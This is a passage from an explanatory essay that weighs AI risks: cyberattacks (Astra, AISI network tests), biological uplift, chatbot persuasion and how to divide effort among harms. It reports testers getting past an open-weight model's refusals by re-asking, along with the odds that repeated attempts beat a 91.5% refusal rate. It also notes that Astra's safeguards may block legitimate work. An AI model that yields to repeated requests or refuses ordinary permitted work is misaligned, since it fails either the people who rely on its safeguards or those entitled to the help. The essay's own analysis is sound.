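AISI's network is weakly defended, so it helps to also consider the tests that led OpenAI to designate Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI says its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with no human help beyond a general goal, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets.

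OpenAI first gave Astra a published test of turning known flaws into working exploits, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

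This is strong evidence that Astra can defeat good software protections. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether Astra meets the definition, which requires "many" such systems, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI presumably has more evidence than it published. It was right to err on the side of caution, because treating a dangerous model as safe would be a much worse mistake than delaying a safe one.

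### Why success in a test isn't damage in the world

AISI's simulated network has no security staff watching for intruders and little of the defensive software that companies often use. A model also faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it access, but does not conclude that it could succeed against well-defended ones.

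Even modest defences could make a big difference to a long attack. Take a model that finishes 60% of its attempts, and suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance that someone notices and stops the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is only about 19%, so the model's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. (The 5% is invented, and a careful model might learn to avoid attention.)

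A successful break-in also doesn't necessarily cause a loss. The attackers have to find something valuable, and then sell it, extort money for it or use it to disrupt a service. The victim may have backups. Attackers can fail at any of these steps, although the ShinyHunters cases show that some succeed.

The tests can also understate the danger. In AISI's simulation the model works alone, while a real criminal can help it when it gets stuck. Criminals can also choose among many targets, so a model that succeeds against only one network in a hundred is still useful to someone who can try ten thousand.

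The misuse-first argument is weakest on the size of the harm. The confirmed cases involve a lot of stolen data but fall far short of the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe. Anyone who puts misuse first because it could cause a catastrophe must therefore expect much worse attacks. That expectation may be reasonable given how quickly scores are rising, but it assumes that AI will keep improving. This means it can't be based on the claim that misuse needs no further advance, and the ranking depends partly on how fast AI research goes.

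### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its cloud systems.

Defenders have some advantages. Software companies can test their code before release, when attackers haven't seen it. AI developers can also give defenders a new model first, as OpenAI is doing with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. If a model finds nearly every flaw before a program comes out, criminals who later use the same model won't find much.

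How long this head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have been due between August and November 2026. However, AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

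A few months is plenty of time to find software flaws, but repairing them everywhere often takes longer. Suppose a company publishes a fix for its software and a hospital installs it 60 days later. If attackers take 20 days to work out the flaw by studying the fix, the hospital is exposed for 40. If AI cuts their work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59. Installing the fix after 10 days instead of 60 would reduce that exposure to nine days, while finding the flaw sooner wouldn't reduce it at all.

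Old systems are harder to protect. If the manufacturer of a hospital scanner no longer issues updates, the scanner stays vulnerable however good the defenders' models are. Anthropic also warns that owners of unusual systems can no longer rely on obscurity for protection, because a model can quickly make sense of an unfamiliar setup.

Attackers can also respond faster to defences. When defenders detected a piece of malware, its makers used to have to spend time and money replacing it. The Russian group's agents did this work automatically, and Anthropic thinks capable attackers could, at least in theory, get around new detection methods faster than defenders can produce them.

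AI probably helps defenders more than attackers when software is new and well maintained, and helps attackers more when it isn't. This could change as AI gets better at making and testing fixes, but someone still has to install them. Governments and hospitals may therefore benefit more from replacing old systems and fixing flaws faster than from buying a better model to find flaws.

### How much developers can block

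Developers have made progress on misuse, which supports the argument that the problem is tractable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors conversations for signs of an attack and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker by itself. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who keeps trying risks a ban, so monitoring matters at least as much as refusals. But bans have limits too, because attackers can use other people's accounts. One criminal used an AI access key stolen from a victim for about three weeks.

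These safeguards also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Developers can monitor only the models they run themselves. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

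### Biological misuse

A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but there is only weak evidence that language models help beginners in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success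 less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect. The models are also well over a year old. In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Practical skill may explain much of the difference, since both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. WDBO reports that Anthropic has blocked research on its models that could have led to biological weapons, so there is real interest in using AI for such work. For now, the case for putting biological misuse first depends much more on how many people an engineered disease could kill than on any help from AI that researchers have measured.

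## Whether AI-written misinformation changes what people believe

Misuse also includes propaganda, which, unlike a cyberattack, does harm only if people see it and believe it. Language models have made false articles almost free to write, but this has probably changed few minds so far, because writing them was never the main obstacle. Long conversations with a chatbot are much more persuasive than articles, but few people can be talked into having one with a stranger's bot, and most of the effect fades within months.

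### Errors, propaganda and lost trust

People use "misinformation" for at least three problems: a chatbot's unintended mistakes, propaganda that someone writes with a model, and a general loss of trust in what is true. Only the propaganda is misuse, and a ranking that merges the three can't show which one people fear.

In their influential sceptical essay *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier set chatbot mistakes aside because they saw no clear way for them to spread and do serious damage. There is a more obvious way now that many voters get election information from AI. In a survey described in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterms?* (2026), one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. A summary that gives the wrong closing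 time for polling stations can mislead thousands of people without a propagandist or a viral post. However, only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source, so many would presumably check what it told them.

Propaganda can also cause chatbots to make mistakes. Models learn from text on the web, and a researcher told SEE Check that a claim "will become a fact" if it appears often enough in the data. A propagandist might therefore publish thousands of articles that hardly anyone reads, hoping that a chatbot will later repeat their claims.

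Loss of trust is harder to study because it can happen without anyone believing a fake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University worries that people will start "doubting everything" and dismiss real footage as fake, according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*. Politicians can exploit this doubt by calling a genuine recording fake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues found limited evidence that it works, and noted that Donald Trump had already tried it with the "Access Hollywood" tape. They also warn that exaggerated alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news.

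### From a post to a changed mind

For propaganda, one can estimate the number of people whose views change by multiplying four quantities:

people reached × share who pay attention × share persuaded × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000,000 people, 10% of them pay attention, 3% of those are persuaded, and a third of those stay persuaded. The campaign then has a lasting effect on 1,000 people. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which keeps the reach at 1,000,000 and changes some of the others.

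| Invented case | Pay attention | Persuaded | Change that lasts | People with a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary propaganda | 10% | 3% | One third | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many posts, competing for the same attention | 10% | 3% | One third | 1,000 |
| Much better targeting | 20% | 6% | One third | 4,000 |
| Ads inviting people to chat with a bot | 1% | 12% | One third | 400 |
| Persuasion inside a chatbot people already use | 50% | 12% | One third | 20,000 |

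Making text cheaper to produce makes no difference in the second row because people don't have time to read ten times as much. A persuasive conversation has less total effect than an ordinary post if hardly anyone agrees to talk, but twenty times as much if people are already talking to the chatbot for other reasons.

### The sceptics' case

Simon and colleagues argued in 2023 that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, but the average internet user saw very few. A small, active group consumed most of them, typically people with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions. Someone who wants to read that an election was stolen can already find more than enough articles, so another thousand won't matter much.

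They made a similar argument about quality. AI can help journalists as well as propagandists, and reliable content is far more common than misleading content. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to shift the overall balance toward misinformation. This is a good argument about the whole information supply, but a propagandist doesn't need to shift that balance to win one close race.

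Later work has mostly strengthened the point about distribution. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) observes that a widely seen post often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than a typical one, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average. PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn* reports that some AI-made clips have had hundreds of millions of views, but its examples include bunnies on a trampoline and cats competing in Olympic diving.

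In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. They see two larger dangers: AI makes propaganda and monitoring easier for groups that previously lacked the capacity, and governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the models.

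The 2023 essay is weakest on persuasion through conversation. It mentions chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but only in a footnote and as "entirely speculative". Researchers have since tested how persuasive such conversations could be, although the chatbots did not spend months befriending people first.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

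The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
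|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

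The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for the canvassers.

None of this directly tests misinformation, since the persuaders argued about policy and charity. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and that these methods increased persuasion more than personalisation did. This supports the sceptics' doubts about tailored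 propaganda but undermines their view that persuasion will stay difficult.

The effects faded a lot. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, most about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. If only 14% of the change lasted in the invented example, as in the policy experiments, the total would fall from 1,000 people to 420. Fading matters less to someone trying to win an election, who can start the conversations a week before the vote.

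The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to reproduce outside a survey. They didn't test many conversations over several months, the effects of which could add up or wear off.

### The price of a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot outside a survey. They advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who used it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

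In survey experiments by Chen and Kalla's team, the chatbot was only about as persuasive as a video or a campaign ad. These results may differ from Hackenburg's because the team used older models and a different style of persuasion. They told the chatbot to build rapport, and in the first experiment it wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than Hackenburg's AI wrote in an average reply. This fits the idea that the volume of information drives the effect, but doesn't prove it.

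Researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video ads. That comparison depends heavily on how much of an ad's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer from the 12 experts they asked was 14%, but the $100 figure uses the lowest answer, 1%. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. So there is little basis for saying that chatbots are already the cheaper way to win votes.

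Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs one of these chatbots, or a government that controls the company, wouldn't need to buy people's attention. The sceptics and the persuasion researchers come closest to agreeing here, because both worry about who controls the models. The danger then comes at least partly from concentrated power, which safeguards against outside propagandists would do little to address.

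### AI in real elections

*Don't Panic (Yet)* reviews the evidence from 2024, when many people expected AI to disrupt elections around the world. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the predicted large effects didn't happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Their conclusion seems right, but the 2024 evidence is a weaker guide to later elections, when models were better and campaigns used them far more.

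The best experimental evidence from that period is *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which AI argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, with more than 2,300 participants, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that roughly a third of the initial change remained weeks later.

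These experiments took place during real campaigns, but they didn't measure AI's effect on the election results. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People can also change how warmly they rate a candidate without changing their vote, and if both campaigns used similar chatbots, some of the effects would cancel out.

AI became much more visible in the 2026 US midterms. The Standard reports that by October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. That is probably an undercount. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the project's researchers write that some ads showed politicians doing things they never did, while others used AI only to improve the visuals. Many ads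 didn't disclose that they used AI.

The spending shows that campaigns find AI useful, perhaps because it saves them from hiring actors and a camera crew, but not that AI made the ads more convincing. Campaigns would presumably have bought much of the same advertising without AI, so an AI-made ad should be compared with the ad they would otherwise have run.

### Coordinated accounts

Coordinated fake accounts could get around some of the limits on distribution. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that imitate how people behave in online communities. A hundred such accounts could reply to one another, make a fringe opinion look popular and adjust their messages as people react. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told The Standard that propagandists can keep making small changes to a post until some versions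 get past moderation. In both cases, easily produced text would help propaganda reach people, a point missing from the sceptics' argument about supply.

The public evidence so far is mostly of attempts to influence people. OpenAI listed four covert influence operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described the company's bans on two more clusters of ChatGPT accounts, which probably originated in China. One cluster was used to write social media posts for a campaign against new US data centres. The bans are evidence that someone tried to influence people, but not that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also has an interest in this case, because it needs data centres and many Americans oppose them independently of any Chinese campaign.

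The effects could be larger in countries with fewer independent news sources. Simon and colleagues admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa. Confidence based on American and European studies shouldn't extend to other countries until someone measures the effects there.

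### Why people may overrate the risk

Disinformation was among the top concerns in the Delphi study, although the measured effects of mass-produced propaganda are small. One possible reason for the concern is the third-person effect, in which people think others are more gullible than they are. Someone who sees a ridiculous fake video of a politician may not believe it but still worry that millions of voters will.

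Past research has also found that people's impressions of how persuasive a message is rarely match its actual effect. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on raters' impressions when it rated its o1 model a "medium risk" for persuasion. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from its thresholds, but such impressions may still influence how experts rank the risk.

Some of the gap may be reasonable, because experts are ranking future harms, while most experiments measure a single conversation with a model that is already out of date. Experts might also be thinking of lost trust, which these experiments don't measure. Still, someone who ranks propaganda near the top should be able to say which of the four numbers in the chain they expect to rise, and it isn't enough to answer that AI can write unlimited text.

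### Field evidence that would change the ranking

Ordinary election results can't settle whether AI-written misinformation changes what people believe. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts have a real conversation with its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over 5% of those, support among everyone contacted rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A simple randomised trial would need roughly 16 million people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. The lack of a visible effect in 2024 therefore rules out a large shift in opinion, but not a small one that could decide an extremely close race.

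Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomising people after they reply. Some campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters. They could randomly assign each person who replies to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, then survey both groups after the election. Detecting a five-point difference would take only about 1,600 people in each group. The campaign would also learn what share of people reply, which matters just as much. If 10% of people talked to the chatbot instead of 0.9%, and the five-point effect held, a million ads would persuade 5,000 people instead of about 440.

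Propaganda should move up the ranking if participation in such trials is high and the effects last or build up over repeated conversations. It should also move up if social media companies' records show that coordinated AI accounts regularly reach many real people who weren't already looking for such content. If participation stays near 1% and most fake accounts mainly talk to one another, propaganda belongs well below cyberattacks.

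Testing whether AI fakes reduce trust in genuine news requires a different experiment. Researchers could show some people a series of AI fakes over several weeks, then ask everyone to judge a mixture of genuine and fake news clips. If the people who had seen the fakes rejected more of the fake clips but not more of the genuine ones, they would have become better at spotting fakes. If they rejected more of both, the fakes would have reduced their trust in genuine news, even if no one had believed the fakes.

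## The case against a single ranking

Anyone who puts one harm first assumes that the harms are separate enough to rank, and usually that the ranking should decide where effort goes. Some researchers reject the first assumption because they think the harms come from the same development. Others think forecasts of AI's effects are too unreliable to support a ranking, so governments should prepare for many harms at once. Even a correct ranking isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget.

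### One development behind several harms

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, calls total unemployment and human extinction "basically the same issue". In her account of extinction, people build AI that does everything better than they can, turn it into agents that pursue their own aims, and fail to give those agents the right aims. Humans then have to compete with more capable agents for money and influence.

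People usually gain money and influence by earning wages, investing, making alliances and persuading others. Grace finds it implausible that AI could beat people at every job but not at investing or politics. If she is right, mass unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of power, much as in the gradual disempowerment argument. If people lost only their jobs to AI, she thinks the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction.

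Grace compares choosing between worries about extinction and job loss to asking whether someone wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. But the comparison works only because a seatbelt prevents both. By her own account, AI that cared about people could prevent extinction and still leave them without jobs. She also accepts that a very capable AI system could kill everyone before it put anyone out of work.

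In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Holden Karnofsky doubts the common assumption that AI will cause mass unemployment long before it transforms the world. If AI replaced America's three million truck drivers, they would find other jobs. To make them permanently unemployable, it would have to outperform them at nearly everything anyone would pay for, including care work and intricate manual work. AI that versatile might not be far from AI that can do everything scientists and engineers do. The scientific AI could come first, since it might not need dexterous robots or a reassuring manner.

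This is a good reason not to assume that mass unemployment will arrive years before the more extreme risks. But Karnofsky sets aside temporary displacement, which he treats as ordinary job turnover. The reduced hiring of young people in the payroll data could be serious even if no one becomes permanently unemployable.

Carlini sees efficiency as the common cause of these risks. Many harms are rare today because they require people, who cost money and sometimes refuse. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow a dissident needed a team of trained agents, any of whom might object or talk to the press. With a language model, a government could read everyone's messages cheaply, without relying on people who might object. The low cost also gives a bank a reason to replace its telephone staff with a model, even if the model is worse at the job.

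Carlini still estimates the odds of the harms separately. In March 2025 he gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He considers human extinction less likely than the nearer harms, and he thinks policies against those harms could later be extended to the extreme ones. He admits this plan fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within weeks, or if people get used to the early harms.

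The table gives cases where one harm comes without another. Only the first has happened.

| Case | Harm that occurs | Harm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted break-ins while US unemployment is 4% | Misuse | Mass unemployment |
| A reliable, obedient model replaces translators | Labour displacement | Misuse |
| AI can do a scientist's job but not a carer's | Automated AI research | Permanent unemployment for everyone |
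| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus | Misuse, possibly extinction | Labour displacement |

The harms are related but separable, and they mostly need different remedies. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their wages, for example, but protecting a hospital's network takes measures such as software updates. The argument that the harms share a cause mainly supports measures that act on that cause, such as slowing AI development.

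Sohl-Dickstein warns against treating different fears about AI as competing scenarios, because he expects many of them to come true at the same time. Suppose two harms each have a 20% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4%, but if the same advance in AI triggers both, it could be as high as 20%. This wouldn't change the expected harm if the damage from each just added up. But the two together would probably do more damage than that, since a government that had just lost much of its income tax would struggle to respond to a wave of cyberattacks. A ranking that scores each harm separately leaves out this extra damage.

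### Dividing a budget

Suppose that spending x on a risk produces a benefit of

w × log x

where the weight, w, reflects both how large the risk is and how much effort helps. Each doubling of spending then brings the same gain, so the first million does far more than the tenth.

For a risk with weight w that already receives x in funding, one more unit of money brings a gain of about w/x. Moving money from a risk with a lower w/x to one with a higher w/x therefore increases the total gain. The best split makes w/x equal for every risk, which means spending in proportion to the weights. With weights of 60, 30 and 10, the three risks would get 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget.

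The next table shows the share of the budget that other splits would waste under those weights. A waste of 18% means a well-divided budget could achieve the same result with 18% less money.

| Split between the three risks | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | None |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 10% |
| Equal thirds | 18% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 30% |

Splitting resources among the risks also limits the loss from a mistaken ranking. If the second risk deserved a weight of 60 and the first only 30, the 60–30–10 split would waste about 19% of the resources. Putting nearly everything into the wrong risk would waste much more.

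The Delphi study estimated the chances of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, from weapons and cyberattacks, and from power centralization at close to 20% each. These figures leave out tractability, so they aren't a proper basis for dividing money among the risks. If money were divided in proportion to them anyway, each risk would get roughly a third, and their order would hardly matter.

The formula describes everyone's spending combined, so a single funder has to consider what others already spend. Suppose others spend 80 units on the first risk, 15 on the second and 5 on the third, and a new funder has 10 to add. With weights of 60, 30 and 10, the funder should give 7.5 to the second risk, 2.5 to the third and nothing to the first. The first risk is still the most important, but it already has more than its 60% share of the total.

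Splitting the money can also be a mistake. Suppose spending x units on a risk achieves nothing if x is below 25, and produces a benefit of w × ln(x/25) above that. With a budget of 100, the 60–30–10 split produces a benefit of 58, while spending everything on the first risk produces 83. Minimums like this are common in research. The trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory was too small to settle the question, so people might have learned very little from three trials a third as large, each on a different risk. Laws are also hard to divide in such proportions.

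Individuals do not need to divide their own time according to the formula. A virologist who spent 60% of the week on labour economics would probably be wasting that time. Sohl-Dickstein expects better results if different groups concentrate on different risks, which could produce a sensible split across society even if almost nobody divides their time that way.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

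Dividing effort among the risks works less well if campaigning about one takes attention away from the others. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that made this complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

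*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint about distraction. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 in the United States in Study 1, 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in Study 2, and 4,800 in the United States in Study 3.

Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened. (No study used every measure except Study 3.)

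The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. "Not significant" means the change was not statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | First test | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 in Study 1 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 | +0.12, not significant |
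| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the complaint, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The reported P value implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 in Study 3, so a large fall is unlikely. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people much less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses.

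Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide little evidence about funding or legislation. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a government can't spend the same £10 million on both, and a committee can't spend the same hour on both extinction and unemployment. The participants weren't legislators, and five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but the main text of their article doesn't report either result. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments to conclude that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

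A better test would be to brief legislators' staff on one randomly chosen risk and then ask them to divide a fixed budget among several. Researchers could also check whether grants and parliamentary hearings on present harms fell as those on existential risk grew, although other events could explain such a change.

Campaigners face a related choice about which harm to mention first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and argue that concern rises when messages describe harms that could affect people personally, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. That fits Carlini's advice to start with risks people already find plausible. But voters worried about their jobs may demand retraining schemes, which would do nothing to make automated AI research safer.

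### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely less on forecasts. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might soon become superintelligent.

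Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that many steps lie between a more capable model and its effects on society. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects the major effects to take decades.

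They think social effects are much harder to predict than technical progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its social impact. Few people foresaw the mental-health problems that some chatbot users have developed, while many wrongly expected AI to manipulate elections. A 2024 essay listed on the pair's page *At a glance* called probabilities of existential risk "too unreliable to inform policy". If they are right, there is little basis for ranking the risks by expected harm.

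They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this includes paying people to report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

But resilience doesn't remove the need to choose between risks. A government still has to decide how much to spend on hospital computers and how much on unemployment insurance. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that employers adopt AI slowly, misuse could spread faster than job losses, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using it.

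### Replies to critics

They made that distinction in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. He argued that AI's unexpected new abilities, including in cybersecurity and biology, could justify extraordinary government restrictions.

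Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such restrictions burden companies and users who haven't harmed anyone, and tend to expand as models improve. They also argued that society has absorbed superhuman tools before. For years, automated programs have been finding software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have made good use of those programs.

They admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, and they don't expect the move to AI to be painless either. They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with an order. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens their case, because a policy that governments are bad at carrying out may not be ready in time.

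One of their predictions is also in doubt. They expected that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. But in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat professional canvassers. The sums were tiny and each canvasser worked alone, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

The most important change in Narayanan and Kapoor's position concerns recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, replying to the writer Scott Alexander, they said that the AI community was nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the models. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve it. By July 2026, this exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan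 (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November that will gather evidence on self-improvement, among other things. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They disagree less with people who put automated AI research first than the slogan "normal technology" suggests, since both groups think a lot depends on whether AI research speeds itself up.

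### Whether resilience would be ready in time

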